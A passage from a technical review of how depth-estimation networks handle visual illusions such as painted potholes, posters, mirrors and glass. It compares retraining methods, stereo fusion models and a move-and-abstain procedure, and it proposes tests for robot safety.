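In the second row, a student with the same adapters, trained only to match a plane fitted to the ring, gets nearly all of the improvement on illusions. The rest of the method mostly keeps depth estimates from getting worse elsewhere in the image.

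Without the preservation loss, the flattening spreads into the background and distorts real objects, as the published example shows. A developer who tested only on NYUv2, the standard indoor set, would have missed this damage, because the AbsRel there was slightly better without the loss (15.3% against 16.0%).

Plain retraining does far more harm. Retraining the decoder, the part that turns features into a depth map, lowers DA-2K accuracy by almost 10 percentage points compared with the version that had no flattening loss. Retraining the encoder does even more harm, despite the low DCS.

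The exact settings matter less. Two other choices of loss weights gave a DCS of about 50 and an end-point error of about 1.9 px. Training for four passes lowered DCS to 53.7 but slightly reduced DA-2K accuracy.

### Weaker results on two other networks

Retraining ZoeDepth with the same losses cut DCS by 43% and CCS by 25%. Its AbsRel on 3D-Visual-Illusion fell from 19% to 13%, which is still far worse than that of the retrained Depth Anything V2.

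Marigold improved mainly on the scores that need no measured depth. DCS fell by 44% and CCS by 40%, but the end-point error fell only from 8.37 to 8.02 px, and the share of pixels wrong by more than 2 px rose from 69.0% to 70.6%. Its root-mean-square error on ordinary rooms grew by 10%. One possible reason is that Marigold's own predictions on the ring were too inaccurate to provide good targets. Nguyen and colleagues call this experiment a feasibility check, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

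### What a network can learn from one photograph

Retraining doesn't remove the ambiguity of a single image. Karim and colleagues simulated scenes in which a real corridor, a display and a mirror produced the same first view. A classifier trained on that view identified the right one a third of the time, the same as guessing. Its input was landmark positions and depths, so the experiment didn't test grain, glare or brushstrokes, which a network could use in a real photograph.

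The student may have learned to use such signs of paint, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as treating any pit-like pattern on a pavement as flat. The 421 training scenes can't show which, because every outlined surface in them really was flat or gently curved. The ordinary street photographs give some protection against the shortcut, since they include kerbs, but they probably contain few open holes.

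The mix of painted and real pits in the training set matters because the network learns to minimize its average error. Suppose that 100 training photographs show pits that look alike, of which 80 are painted and 20 are real. If the network can't tell them apart, it has to give one answer for all of them, and "flat" has the smallest mean absolute error. It will then be wrong about all 20 real pits, and it would be dangerous in a city where nearly every apparent pit is real.

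### How to test for flattened hazards

Leaving a pothole out of the depth map would hardly change a model's score on standard benchmarks. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road looks towards a pothole 8 cm deep. A line of sight that would meet intact asphalt at 6 m instead meets the bottom of the hole at 6 × 1.58 / 1.5 = 6.32 m. If the student predicts intact asphalt there, its depth is wrong by only 5%, well within the factor of 1.25 that δ1 allows. The error also leaves the depth order of most point pairs unchanged, so it would hardly affect the DA-2K score either.

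The preservation results could also miss small losses of real relief, because the reported error is high. Nguyen and colleagues report an AbsRel of about 16% on NYUv2, both for the student and for the version without the flattening loss. Ali and colleagues measured 4.3% for the unmodified network after fitting scale and shift separately for each image. The difference probably comes from the scoring.

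A direct test would compare real hazards with pictures of the same hazards:

1. Measure potholes, kerbs, downward steps and open doorways with a lidar, at sites that played no part in training.
2. Photograph each from the robot's camera height. Then print the photograph at life size, corrected for the slant of the surface, and mount it on a flat surface at the same distance.
3. Run the teacher and the student on both scenes, with and without the surroundings.
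4. Fit scale and shift outside the hazard, and divide the predicted relief by the measured relief.
5. Count how many real hazards keep at least half of their relief, and how many prints stay flat.

The teacher's results are needed to tell whether retraining caused the student to miss real depth. If the student recovers 10% of a pothole's depth and the teacher recovers 60%, retraining caused the loss. If the teacher also recovers only 10%, the hole was already too faint for the original network.

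Each type of hazard should have its own score because the consequences differ. If the student predicts a flat surface where there is a doorway, a robot may only take a detour, but the same error at a stairwell could make it fall. The test also needs many examples, because even if the student preserves all of 60 real holes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

Developers could train the student on the same kind of material, using both paintings and real holes of measured depth. This mix would reward the student for detecting evidence of paint rather than flattening every apparent pit.

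### Other changes to the training data

Yao and colleagues provide a much larger set of 178,912 relabelled video frames. However, they froze the weights of their one-image branch, a copy of Depth Anything V2, so their results don't show what retraining it on those frames would achieve.

Depth labels from a pair of cameras avoid the errors of a teacher model that misjudges posters. In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 2 million real captures and 1 million synthetic ones. A two-image network labels the depth in the real captures, and it should place an ordinary poster at the same depth as its wall.

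Their model, LingBot-Depth, takes a photograph and readings from a depth camera. During training, the software hides 60% to 90% of the depth patches, including every patch where the sensor returned nothing, and the model has to fill them in. It works as a one-image estimator when every depth patch is hidden. Testing that mode on posters would show whether correct labels are enough. Training took 128 GPUs about a week, far more computation than Grounded Self-Distillation needs.

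Computer-generated scenes can supply exact depth for mirrors and screens as well, but the developer must first decide which depth the network should return. *EfficientDepth* (2025) describes an estimator designed to return the depth of reflected objects, because software that renders a scene from new viewpoints needs it. In its example photographs, the first version of Depth Anything also returned the depth of reflected objects, while Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro returned the depth of the mirror's surface. V2's synthetic training data may explain the change, but Depth Anything 3 also relies on a teacher network trained on synthetic data, and it returns depths behind the glass for more mirrors.

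A useful synthetic training set for flat pictures would contain each corridor twice, once as real geometry and once as a poster, with varied frames, lighting and paper grain. Training on glass alone may not help with posters. Karim and colleagues took a Depth Anything variant that had been fine-tuned for transparent surfaces and tested it on one photograph of a poster. Its error was 2.5 times as large inside the poster as outside. The result is only weak evidence, because the variant normally needs some depth readings as input and didn't have them.

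Giving known failures more weight in training can backfire. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder of the small Depth Anything V2 model on indoor photographs and assigned 20% of the training loss to regions their audit had labelled as object boundaries. On one set of training images, the error in those regions fell to 0.173, compared with 0.312 without the extra weight. On new images, the boundary error was 0.020 higher than when they gave the same weight to randomly placed regions. The network had apparently fitted the particular training regions.

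Grounded Self-Distillation improved results on new photographs, so it doesn't share that failure. But the random regions are still a control worth copying. If a student trained with its outlines moved to the wrong photographs predicted equally flat depth for posters, it would have learned to flatten surfaces in general.

Any retrained network should also beat an alternative that needs no retraining, which is to mask the picture before estimating depth. Kim et al. (2026), in *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis*, found that Depth Anything 3 sometimes predicted a flat surface for a mirror and sometimes a hole. When they masked the mirror in the input, it consistently predicted a plane. The method depends on finding the mirror, and their results got worse as the masks became less accurate. To work on posters, the method would need a detector that never masks a real doorway.

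## Combining one-image and two-image depth

One-image estimators and two-image matching fail on largely different surfaces. The learned prior in a one-image estimator helps on mirrors, glass and blank walls, where matching finds the wrong point or none. The same prior misleads the estimator on flat pictures, which matching handles well at close range. A system that combines both could do better than either alone, but only if it can identify which is more reliable at each pixel.

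| Surface | One-image depth | Depth from matching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed corridor | often the depicted depth | the paper | matching |
| Mirror | often the glass | the reflected scene | one-image |
| Clear glass | often the pane | whatever is behind it | one-image |
| Blank wall | usually the wall | no reliable match | one-image |
| Black doorway painted on a wall | often an opening | no reliable match inside the black area | neither |

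The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two disparities, where c is the system's confidence in the match, from 0 to 1:

d = c · d_match + (1 − c) · d_one

For a surface 2 m from the stereo camera in the earlier examples, the correct disparity is 22.05 px. If the surface is a poster showing a corridor wall 6 m away, matching gives 22.05 px and the one-image estimator gives 7.35 px. With a weight of c = 0.95 on matching, the average is 21.3 px, or 2.07 m. If the surface is a mirror reflecting a chair, matching gives 14.7 px, and a one-image estimator that detects the glass gives 22.05 px. With c = 0.1, the average is again 21.3 px. But if the system misclassifies the poster as a window and sets c to 0.1, the average is 8.8 px, which puts the poster 5 m away, while matching alone gives the correct 2 m.

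In both examples the larger disparity is the correct one, so a system could always keep the nearer of the two surfaces. This rule needs no confidence value, and it works for mirrors, glass and pictures that look deep. It fails on pictures that seem to stand out from their surface, such as the painted cube on which Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network still failed. It also reports a surface across a real doorway whenever the one-image estimator mistakes the opening for a flat surface.

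### How Stereo Anywhere works

Bartolomei and colleagues built their network, Stereo Anywhere, on the two-image network RAFT-Stereo. (It is not StereoAnything, one of the networks that Yao and colleagues tested on pictures.) It matches the two photographs as usual, and it also matches two depth maps:

1. Build a cost volume, the table of matching scores, from the two photographs. This is the image volume.
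2. Run Depth Anything V2, with frozen weights, on each photograph.
3. Compute which way the surface faces at each point of the two depth maps, and score these directions against each other along each row. These scores form the depth-map volume.
4. Use the depth-map volume to compute a coarse disparity and a confidence for each pixel.
5. Fit one scale and one shift that bring both depth maps close to the coarse disparities, with more weight on confident pixels.
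6. Start from the scaled left depth map and refine it over 32 rounds, using scores from both volumes.

All points on a flat wall face the same way, so their directions are ambiguous except at edges. The software therefore divides the depth range into eight bands and allows matches only within a band. A small network then refines the scores.

The confidence measures how clearly one match stands out. For each pixel, the software converts the scores along the row into probabilities p₁ to p_N that add up to 1, and computes their entropy H:

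C = 1 − H / log₂ N, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

C is 1 if a single column has all the probability and 0 if every column has the same share. The volumes have a quarter of the photograph's resolution, so a photograph 640 px wide gives N = 160. Two equally good matches give H = 1 and C = 0.86, so the formula alone barely lowers C when a pattern fits in two places. Training can compensate, because Bartolomei and colleagues train C to be low wherever the coarse disparity is wrong.

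This confidence describes the depth-map volume, not the match between the photographs. It affects the scaling and a correction for mirrors. The refinement network has to learn how to choose between matching and the prior, because no explicit weight like c controls that choice.

A false corridor may harm the depth-map volume less than expected. Its creases follow lines printed on the paper, so they shift between the two depth maps by the paper's disparity. If Depth Anything V2 produces the same false corridor in both photographs, matching the two depth maps should still give roughly the right distance. However, the false corridor remains in the scaled depth map, and refinement starts from that map.

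### Weakening matches behind a mirror

On a mirror, the image volume has a strong peak at the disparity of the reflection. To counter this, the software finds pixels where the scaled left and right depth maps agree and where either the scaled depth is nearer than the coarse disparity would place it or the confidence is low. At those pixels, it reduces the scores of all matches behind the scaled depth map by up to 10%. Bartolomei and colleagues call this truncation and show an example in which it makes the predicted mirror much smoother.

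Truncation partly applies the rule of keeping the nearer surface and has the same weakness. A painted block that seems to rise out of the road can make the scaled depth nearer than the coarse disparity indicates, so the software could weaken the correct match. MonoTrap probably doesn't test this much, since its patterns imitate holes and transparent surfaces.

### Training on deliberately corrupted matches

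Bartolomei and colleagues trained the network only on SceneFlow, which contains no mirrors or transparent objects. Matching works so well there that the network would learn to ignore the one-image depth. The team therefore corrupts part of one volume at random during training, in one of three ways:

- shifting the scores, so that the peak lies at a wrong disparity, as it does on a mirror
- adding random noise, to imitate blank walls, repeated patterns and hidden areas
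- adding a false peak at zero disparity, for the same purpose

Corrupting either the image volume or the depth-map volume forces the network to rely on the other. The team also sometimes replaces the one-image depth map with the true depth map, which encourages the network to use the one-image branch.

The network should ignore the one-image depth of a poster, and corrupting the depth-map volume during training partly prepares it to do so. But the corruption leaves the depth map itself unchanged, so the network doesn't train on a convincing false scene. A stricter test during training would insert the depth of a corridor into the one-image map wherever the scene contains a flat wall.

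### What the combination gains

In their ablation, Bartolomei and colleagues compared versions of their model with and without each component, using Booster and the ordinary rooms of Middlebury 2014 as test data.

| Version | Booster bad-2 | Booster EPE | Middlebury bad-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 17.84% | 3.59 px | 11.15% |
| One-image depth added, no retraining | 15.85% | 3.05 px | 14.96% |
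| One-image depth added, with retraining | 14.94% | 3.03 px | 9.62% |
| Depth-map volume and scaling added | 11.33% | 1.87 px | 7.67% |
| Corruption and truncation added | 9.01% | 1.21 px | 6.96% |

The depth-map volume and scaling bring the largest improvement on Booster. The last row of the ablation adds corruption and truncation together, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The ablation was not repeated on MonoTrap, so it doesn't show which components keep flat pictures from fooling the network.

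On MonoTrap, the full Stereo Anywhere network has an AbsRel of 3.50%, compared with 5.01% for RAFT-Stereo. Depth Anything V2, which supplies its one-image depth maps, has an error of 27.92% even after a robust fit to the true depth, so Stereo Anywhere corrects most of the errors in those maps. Its lead over RAFT-Stereo probably has little to do with the illusions, though, because Bartolomei and colleagues report that the patterns don't affect two-image networks. In the example images, those networks' errors lie near the left border and in areas without texture.

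The override can fail, as another experiment showed. Bartolomei and colleagues replaced Depth Anything V2 with other one-image estimators, and all of these versions beat RAFT-Stereo on Booster. But on Middlebury 2021, another set of ordinary rooms, the version with Depth Pro had a bad-2 of 15.13% and an end-point error of 8.97 px, against 12.05% and 1.81 px for RAFT-Stereo. They attribute this to several scenes on which Depth Pro itself failed. A bad enough one-image map can therefore make the result much worse than plain matching, and the design does not prevent a poster from producing such a map.

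The combination also helps on glass. On the transparent objects in LayeredFlow, Stereo Anywhere is wrong by more than 3 px at 57.66% of the measured points, compared with 79.02% for RAFT-Stereo. Fine-tuning Stereo Anywhere on Booster lowers its error rate to 25.63%. On an A100 GPU, Stereo Anywhere takes 0.63 seconds and uses 6.3 GB of memory for a pair of 1,024 × 1,024-pixel photographs, while RAFT-Stereo takes 0.36 seconds and uses 2.6 GB.

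### Asking a vision-language model about glass and mirrors

Yao and colleagues predict an explicit confidence in the match, and use a vision-language model to do it. Their fusion model works as follows:

1. A two-image branch computes a disparity map, and a frozen copy of Depth Anything V2 computes relative inverse depth from the left photograph.
2. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B receives the left photograph, both maps and a written question. The system uses the model's internal features, not its written answer.
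3. An image generator, FLUX, turns random noise into a map, guided by those features. A small network combines this map with the matching scores to give a confidence for each pixel.
4. Another small network predicts the scale and shift for the one-image depth. Where confidence is low, it borrows the values from confident neighbours, so a mirror can get its scale from the frame or the wall.
5. A final network merges the aligned one-image depth, the matched disparity and the confidence.

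Yao and colleagues begin the question with "Are there any transparent or reflective objects?" and give mirrors, glass, windows and showcases as examples. They instruct FLUX to produce a mask of the same objects. Neither prompt includes paintings, posters or screens. They explain that the patterns that mislead one-image depth estimators are too complex and varied to describe precisely in text, so they ask about materials on which matching fails.

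The model's resistance to pictures therefore comes from matching. During training, the correct confidence is 1 wherever the matched disparity is close to the true one, as it is on most posters. The language model doesn't need to recognise a picture as long as it doesn't mistake it for glass. The most revealing test would be a life-size print of a shop window or a mirror, because the question directs the language model to those objects, and a wrongly low confidence would give the matched disparity too little weight in the average.

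| Test | Measure | Fusion model | RAFT-Stereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, prints and screens | EPE | 1.77 px | 1.62 px |
| Paintings, prints and screens | bad-2 | 26.72% | 24.32% |
| Paintings, prints and screens | bad-5 | 3.60% | 2.97% |
| Booster, transparent surfaces | EPE | 7.32 px | 9.55 px |
| Booster, transparent surfaces | bad-2 | 56.77% | 67.84% |
| Booster, other surfaces | EPE | 1.76 px | 3.13 px |
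| Booster, other surfaces | bad-2 | 10.06% | 13.10% |

On pictures, the fusion model is no better than plain stereo. RAFT-Stereo does slightly better, but the differences mean little because the reference is misaligned for some of the monitors. The fusion model had trained on almost 179,000 frames of illusions, which RAFT-Stereo probably had not, but this gave it no visible advantage on this test.

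The gain is on Booster, where more than half of the pixels on transparent surfaces are still wrong by more than 2 px. Yao and colleagues claim the best performance in all regions, but Depth Anything V2 and aligned Depth Pro have slightly smaller mean errors on transparent surfaces.

Stereo Anywhere does better on Booster as a whole, with a bad-2 of 9.01% against 13.84% for the fusion model. The two teams report almost identical scores for RAFT-Stereo, so the comparison is reasonably fair. This kind of gain evidently doesn't require a language model.

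### Where the fusion model's gain comes from

Yao and colleagues' ablation also uses Booster. The scores in its last row match the fusion model's scores on transparent surfaces, so the ablation seems to cover only those surfaces.

| Version | EPE | bad-2 | bad-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 15.11 px | 80.38% | 61.32% |
| One-image depth merged at the end | 8.36 px | 69.89% | 47.47% |
| One-image depth merged at the end, one-image features in the matching branch | 9.25 px | 68.46% | 45.86% |
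| One-image features, one-image depth repeated in every refinement round | 10.40 px | 81.94% | 50.17% |
| Full model with the language model | 7.32 px | 56.77% | 36.45% |

Most of the fall in mean error comes from merging one-image depth at the end. Feeding the same depth into every refinement round makes bad-2 slightly higher than with matching alone, and Yao and colleagues conclude that reusing an uncertain prior this way can do harm.

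The full model lowers bad-2 by about 12 percentage points compared with the third row. Yao and colleagues credit the language model's reasoning ability, but the full model also adds FLUX and a learned confidence map. The ablation lists no version that predicts the same map with a small ordinary network, so we don't know how much the language model's general knowledge contributes.

Training took almost 20 days on four H100 GPUs, or about 1,900 GPU-hours, although the team adapted only small parts of Qwen2-VL and FLUX. Stereo Anywhere needed three passes through SceneFlow on one A100, starting from a trained RAFT-Stereo. A developer who only needs to handle pictures at close range has little reason to train either, since plain RAFT-Stereo already handles them. The extra training makes sense for a robot that also encounters mirrors, glass and blank walls.

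### How newer stereo networks use one-image priors

Many recent two-image networks include one-image depth because it makes them more accurate on unfamiliar scenes. This could make flat pictures fool them again. The multi-view transformers VGGT and DUSt3R can also use both parallax and strong priors, and they make large errors on pictures.

The risk depends partly on where a method uses the one-image prior. *BridgeDepth* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier designs. FoundationStereo adapts features from Depth Anything V2 for matching. MonSter scales a one-image depth map and then corrects the remaining errors pixel by pixel.

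BridgeDepth first uses matching to reduce 40 candidate disparities at each pixel to two, without input from the one-image features. The network then passes information both ways, so the one-image features help choose between the candidates and the matches correct the one-image features. This order should help on a detailed poster, because the two candidates should include the disparity of the poster's surface and usually exclude that of the depicted scene. Along with disparities, BridgeDepth returns a corrected one-image depth map. If that map shows a flat poster where Depth Anything V2 shows a corridor, the correction works on pictures.

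*PromptStereo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the prior further into the network by replacing the usual refinement unit with the decoder of Depth Anything V2, including its trained weights. The part that produces the final disparity therefore starts out as a one-image depth estimator. Refinement starts from the weighted average given earlier, with a confidence that a small network computes from the features of both photographs. In every round, the decoder also receives the difference between the current disparity and the one-image depth, after the software puts both on a common scale.

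A large difference between the one-image and two-image depths can mean that either is wrong. On a poster, the error is in the one-image depth, while on a mirror it is in the match between the photographs. The network can tell these cases apart only with further evidence, such as how well the photographs match or what the surface looks like. Posters and reflections both match well, so the network has to rely on the surface's appearance, which a good picture imitates.

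### What the published tests cover

Wang and colleagues compared several of these networks on Booster, after training on SceneFlow alone and after training on larger mixtures of data.

| Network | bad-2, SceneFlow only | bad-2, larger mixture |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 16.36% | not given |
| MonSter | 19.17% | 11.55% |
| BridgeDepth | 14.74% | 11.25% |
| FoundationStereo | not given | 5.15% |
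| PromptStereo | 12.13% | 3.67% |

A one-image prior doesn't guarantee better results even on the materials it should help with, since MonSter has more bad pixels than RAFT-Stereo after the same training. For PromptStereo, the larger training mixture cuts the error by more than two thirds.

These scores don't show how the networks treat a poster. Besides Booster, Wang and colleagues report results on street scenes, rooms and driving in bad weather. Guan and colleagues report results on synthetic scenes, streets and rooms, with example images from Booster. In all of these, a prior that gives a flat picture the depth of the scene it shows would barely lower a network's score. MonoTrap remains the most relevant evidence, and Stereo Anywhere did not reintroduce the illusion there. But Stereo Anywhere's developers trained it on corrupted volumes, while Wang and colleagues describe only standard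 augmentations, so the result may not hold for PromptStereo.

### Measuring how much of the prior gets through

A tester can measure the prior's influence directly in a network with a separate one-image branch:

1. Photograph a poster with the stereo camera.
2. Run the network normally and record the disparity on the poster.
3. Paint over the picture with plain grey in a copy of the left photograph. Check that the one-image branch now predicts a flat surface.
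4. Run the network again, giving the copy to the one-image branch and the original pair to the matching branch.
5. Divide the change in the network's disparity by the change in the scaled one-image disparity.

Suppose the poster is 2 m away, and changing the one-image disparity from 7.35 to 22.05 px changes the network's output from 20.5 to 22.0 px. About 10% of the one-image error then reaches the output, and at 20.5 px the poster appears to be 2.15 m away instead of 2 m.

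The share of the one-image error that gets through may rise with distance, because the matching evidence gets weaker, and close-range tests would not reveal this rise. If half of the error, measured in disparity, gets through for a picture 20 m away that shows something at 60 m, the network places the picture at 30 m.

Tests should also include pictures with blank areas, such as a black doorway painted on a wall. Even a plain two-image network has to guess the depth inside the doorway, because there is no detail to match between the images. A combined network has learned to use one-image depth when matching fails, so it may report an opening. A camera that projects a pattern of dots could add detail to match, if the paint reflects enough of the light.

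Replacing the one-image estimator would address the error at its source. Tan and colleagues report that LingBot-Depth, which learned partly from depth computed by a two-image network, gives FoundationStereo a stronger prior than Depth Anything V2 does. Another candidate is Nguyen and colleagues' retrained student, which has the same architecture as the large Depth Anything V2. If the student wrongly flattens a real pothole, matching could still recover the hole at close range.

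## Moving the camera, and declining to answer

A robot with one camera can get a second view by moving, and unlike a fixed stereo pair, it can choose how far and in which direction to move. If no movement it can make would show whether a corridor is real or a printed picture, it can decline to answer instead of guessing. Karim and colleagues combine these two options in a decision procedure called Intervene3D.

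### Testing four explanations of one image

Intervene3D starts with a photograph and the depth map that a single-image estimator produces from it. It then considers four explanations for what a marked region of the photograph shows.

| Explanation | First physical surface | What a sidestep does to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Real scene | the scene itself | near details shift more than far ones |
| Flat panel | the poster, painted wall or screen | all details shift together, as one flat surface |
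| Mirror | the mirror's glass | same as a real scene |
| Clear pane | the pane | same as a real scene |

The procedure is as follows:

1. For each explanation, predict the view after every permitted movement.
2. Choose the movement that best separates the pair of explanations that is hardest to tell apart.
3. Make the movement and take a second photograph.
4. Measure how far each prediction is from the new view.
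5. Report the best explanation and its first physical surface, or abstain if no permitted movement could rule out a remaining rival.

The simulations permitted 33 movements: steps of 5, 10, 20 or 30 cm in six directions, turns of 5 or 10 degrees in four directions, and staying put.

Suppose a robot's camera, with a focal length of 700 pixels, views a corridor that seems to run from 2 m to 6 m away, and the robot steps 0.10 m sideways. If the corridor is a picture on a panel 2 m away, every detail shifts by 700 × 0.10 / 2 = 35 px. If it is real, details at 2 m also shift by 35 px, but details at 6 m shift by only 11.7 px. The shift at the far end therefore differs by 23.3 px between the two cases. Turning on the spot would not help, because it moves a point in the image by the same amount whatever its depth.

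A car approaching a painted wall moves forwards instead. If the wall is 20 m ahead and the car drives 2 m closer, a painted detail 100 px from the centre of the image moves out to 111 px. A real object 60 m away that started at the same point in the image would move only to 103 px. Within 10 px of the centre, where a painted road might have its vanishing point, the difference is less than a pixel. At 40 miles per hour the car covers those 2 m in about a tenth of a second, so the evidence builds up quickly. Karim and colleagues did not test such distances, as their simulated panels were 1.2 to 2.5 m away.

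### Choosing the movement

The procedure relies on two quantities, separability and identifiability. For explanations i and j and a movement a,

separability Δᵢⱼ(a) = distance between the views that i and j predict after a

identifiability Iᵢⱼ = the largest Δᵢⱼ(a) over all permitted movements

In simulation, the distance is the root-mean-square difference in landmark positions, in pixels, plus 4 px for each landmark visible under only one of the explanations. A movement separates a pair if the distance is at least 1 px. If any remaining pair has an identifiability below 1 px, the system abstains. Identifiability depends on the robot as well as the scene, because a longer reach can make a pair separable.

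For example, a robot facing the same corridor might have room to step 10 cm to its left or 5 cm to its right. If the surface is a mirror, only the step to the right would bring the reflection of a marker on the robot into view. Counting that marker and one landmark at the far end of the corridor gives these separabilities in pixels:

| Step | Panel or real scene | Panel or mirror | Mirror or real scene | Sum | Smallest |
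|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm left | 23.3 | 23.3 | 0 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 5 cm right | 11.7 | 15.7 | 4 | 31.3 | 4 |

Maximising the sum of the separabilities selects the step to the left, which would identify a panel but can't distinguish a mirror from a real corridor. The maximin rule, which maximises the smallest separability, selects the step to the right, which can identify any of the three. The rule excludes pairs that no movement separates, because one such pair would make the minimum zero for every movement.

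After the camera moves, the system multiplies each explanation's probability by exp(−e), where e is the distance in pixels between its prediction and the new view. If one explanation's error is 5 px larger than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 150. The system answers only if one explanation has a probability above 45% and no other ties with it.

### Why panes and mirrors look like openings

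A flat pane bends light as it enters and bends it back as it leaves, so each ray keeps its original direction but is slightly displaced. Seen nearly head-on through 6 mm of window glass, everything behind the pane appears about 2 mm closer. This apparent scene stays in place as the camera moves, so its details shift just as they would through an open window.

A mirror also shows an apparent scene that stays in place, as described for stereo matching, but an observer can detect the mirror from its own reflection. Suppose a robot with a light fixed to its camera squarely faces a mirror 2 m away. The reflected light appears 4 m away. When the robot steps 0.10 m sideways, the reflection moves with it and stays at the same point in the image, while a real, stationary light 4 m away would shift by 17.5 px. If the mirror is small or angled so that the robot never sees itself, the robot cannot distinguish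 it from an opening by moving.

Real panes also reflect some light. When Karim and colleagues gave their simulated panes a reflectance of 5.4% to 13.8%, at least one camera movement distinguished the real scene from its rivals in 48.1% of real scenes, compared with none when the panes were perfectly clear. But because panes and mirrors now reflected the same markers, the share of mirrors that at least one movement could identify fell from 69.3% to 25.2%. Brightness could help tell panes from mirrors, but the simulation recorded only whether a marker was visible.

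### Results in simulation

The main simulation leaves out panes. Its real corridors, panels and mirrors look identical in the first view, so a classifier limited to that view cannot distinguish them. In 37.2% of the scenes, no permitted movement reveals which one is present, either because a display tracks the viewer or because a mirror never shows the robot.

| Method | Scenes answered | Correct answers | Abstained although a movement could decide |
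|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, one fixed sidestep | 100% | 62.2% | 0% |
| Random movement | 20.9% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Longest step | 39.6% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Summed rule | 43.1% | 100% | 30.9% |
| Maximin rule | 61.0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Maximin rule, forced to answer | 100% | 79.9% | 0% |

Without abstention, the version with the summed rule gave confident answers on 76.4% of the scenes that no movement could settle. Allowing it to abstain reduced this to zero. Forcing the maximin rule to answer raised the share of scenes it got right from 61.0% to 79.9%, but the additional answers were right only about half the time. The extra correct answers don't justify the extra errors for a robot that could crash by acting on a wrong one.

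These perfect scores mainly show that the procedure is consistent, because the same formulas generate the scenes, predict the views and determine which scenes a movement can settle. A somewhat harder test added errors of 0.6 px to the landmark positions and 2% to their depths. With the summed rule, 99.6% of answers were still correct, and the system never gave a confident answer on a scene that no movement could settle.

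Allowing the camera to sidestep up to 1 m instead of 0.30 m helped, but the maximin rule still abstained in 29.3% of scenes, down from 39.0%.

With a clear pane added as a fourth explanation, the system abstains on every real scene and every pane, because it can't distinguish them. A robot that considered all four explanations could never confirm that an open doorway was open. With the reflecting panes, the system still abstains on 55.9% of real scenes.

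### Surfaces that are not on the list

Intervene3D can only choose among four explanations. Karim and colleagues tested it on curved mirrors, curved screens and a water-like surface, none of which was among the four. On 60% to 66% of these scenes, it wrongly identified the surface as one of them.

They added an adequacy test, which makes the system abstain if the best explanation is more than 2 px from the new view. On strongly curved mirrors, wrong answers fell from 56.8% to 12.4%. Across the three main types of unlisted surface, they fell only from 62.5% to 49.1%. With the water-like surface, the system abstained on just 4.2% of scenes because one of the listed explanations, most often the mirror, nearly always fitted within 2 px.

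Adding the missing surface to the list works only if the description is accurate. Given each mirror's exact curvature, the system identified curved mirrors correctly whenever it answered, but it was wrong on 43% of those scenes when it used one standard curvature for all of them.

### One movement on real photographs

Yao and colleagues photographed many of their scenes from several positions, so Karim and colleagues could treat a second photograph as the view after the camera had moved. They tested 12 networks that estimate depth from a single image, using 135 regions on printed sheets and posters. The camera typically moved 20 cm and turned 22 degrees, which was more rotation than the simulations allowed.

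With real photographs, the procedure tests whether the marked region is better explained as a real scene or as a flat panel. For the real scene, it uses the network's depth map. For the panel, it fits a plane to the depth map in a ring 24 pixels wide around the region. It warps the second photograph into the first view under each explanation and keeps the explanation whose warped image more closely matches the first photograph in brightness.

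Moving the camera once reduced the median surface error from 4.35% to 2.98%, or from 8.7 to 6.0 cm for a poster 2 m away. The median fell for all 12 networks and in 42 of the 44 scenes, but in 9.3% of cases the result was worse than the network's original estimate.

In 663 cases, the two explanations placed the surface more than 2% apart, and the procedure correctly chose the panel in 64.4% of them. Every marked region was a panel, so a program that always answered "panel" would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the procedure could only make the dangerous mistake of treating a flat picture as a real scene, and not the opposite mistake of reporting a panel across an open doorway.

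The experiment also gave the procedure information that a robot would have to obtain itself. People marked the regions by hand. Karim and colleagues used reference depth outside each region to align the network's depth map, and reference depth across the image to work out the camera's positions. Accuracy was lower where those positions were less certain. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a 1-degree error in the recorded turn shifts the middle of the image by 12 pixels, so a robot would need good wheel or inertial sensors, or plenty of detail in the surroundings.

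### A monitor, a mirror and a small light

Karim and colleagues also made two hand-held recordings, one of a photograph on a monitor and one of a wall mirror. Three printed markers gave the camera's position in every frame, and a small light on the camera provided the reflection needed to recognise a mirror. The possible explanations were the real scene, a panel and a mirror, and the procedure was correct in 90.2% of cases on the monitor and 87.7% on the mirror.

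On the mirror, choosing the movement by the maximin rule gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the longest movement and 33.3% for a random one. But the summed rule reached 86.4%, so maximin's large advantage over it in simulation almost disappeared. When the researchers restricted the procedure to 12 randomly chosen movements, the gap between the two rules grew to 2.9 percentage points. These results come from one mirror, and the researchers located the light using other frames from the same recording, so accuracy on an unfamiliar mirror could be lower.

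Without a light, the procedure mostly abstained, as expected from the geometry. It gave no answer for 75.8% of 1,433 mirror regions from hand-held videos. It gave an answer more than 10% from the true surface for 5.0% of all regions, compared with 35.3% for the networks. Much of that drop comes from answering less often, and about 21% of the answers it gave were still wrong by more than 10%.

### Abstention on stereo photographs

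A stereo camera provides a second view from a fixed distance to the side, 63 mm in Yao and colleagues' recordings. Karim and colleagues applied the two-explanation procedure to the 404 photographs that passed their flatness check, again with 12 networks. The procedure returned no answer in 69.8% of cases.

| Category | Abstained | Answers that chose the panel | Median error of answers | Network's median error |
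|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sheet on a table | 74.1% | 64.1% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Poster beside an object | 82.0% | 67.3% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Monitor within the frame | 87.8% | 72.9% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Monitor filling the frame | 33.3% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 7.5% |

Accuracy is 2.5% for monitors that fill the frame because the ring falls on the wall behind them, so the "panel" that the procedure tests lies behind the screen. The network's estimate is closer to the screen and matches the photographs better, so the procedure's answer is "real scene", which is wrong but changes the distance very little. These monitors account for more than half of all answers and lower the overall accuracy from about 67% to 32.3%.

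The test abstains when the two warped photographs differ by a median of less than 2 grey levels. This may happen because the picture is blank, or because the network already places it close to the plane, in which case abstaining does no harm. But the threshold also excluded two thirds of the photographs that fooled a network.

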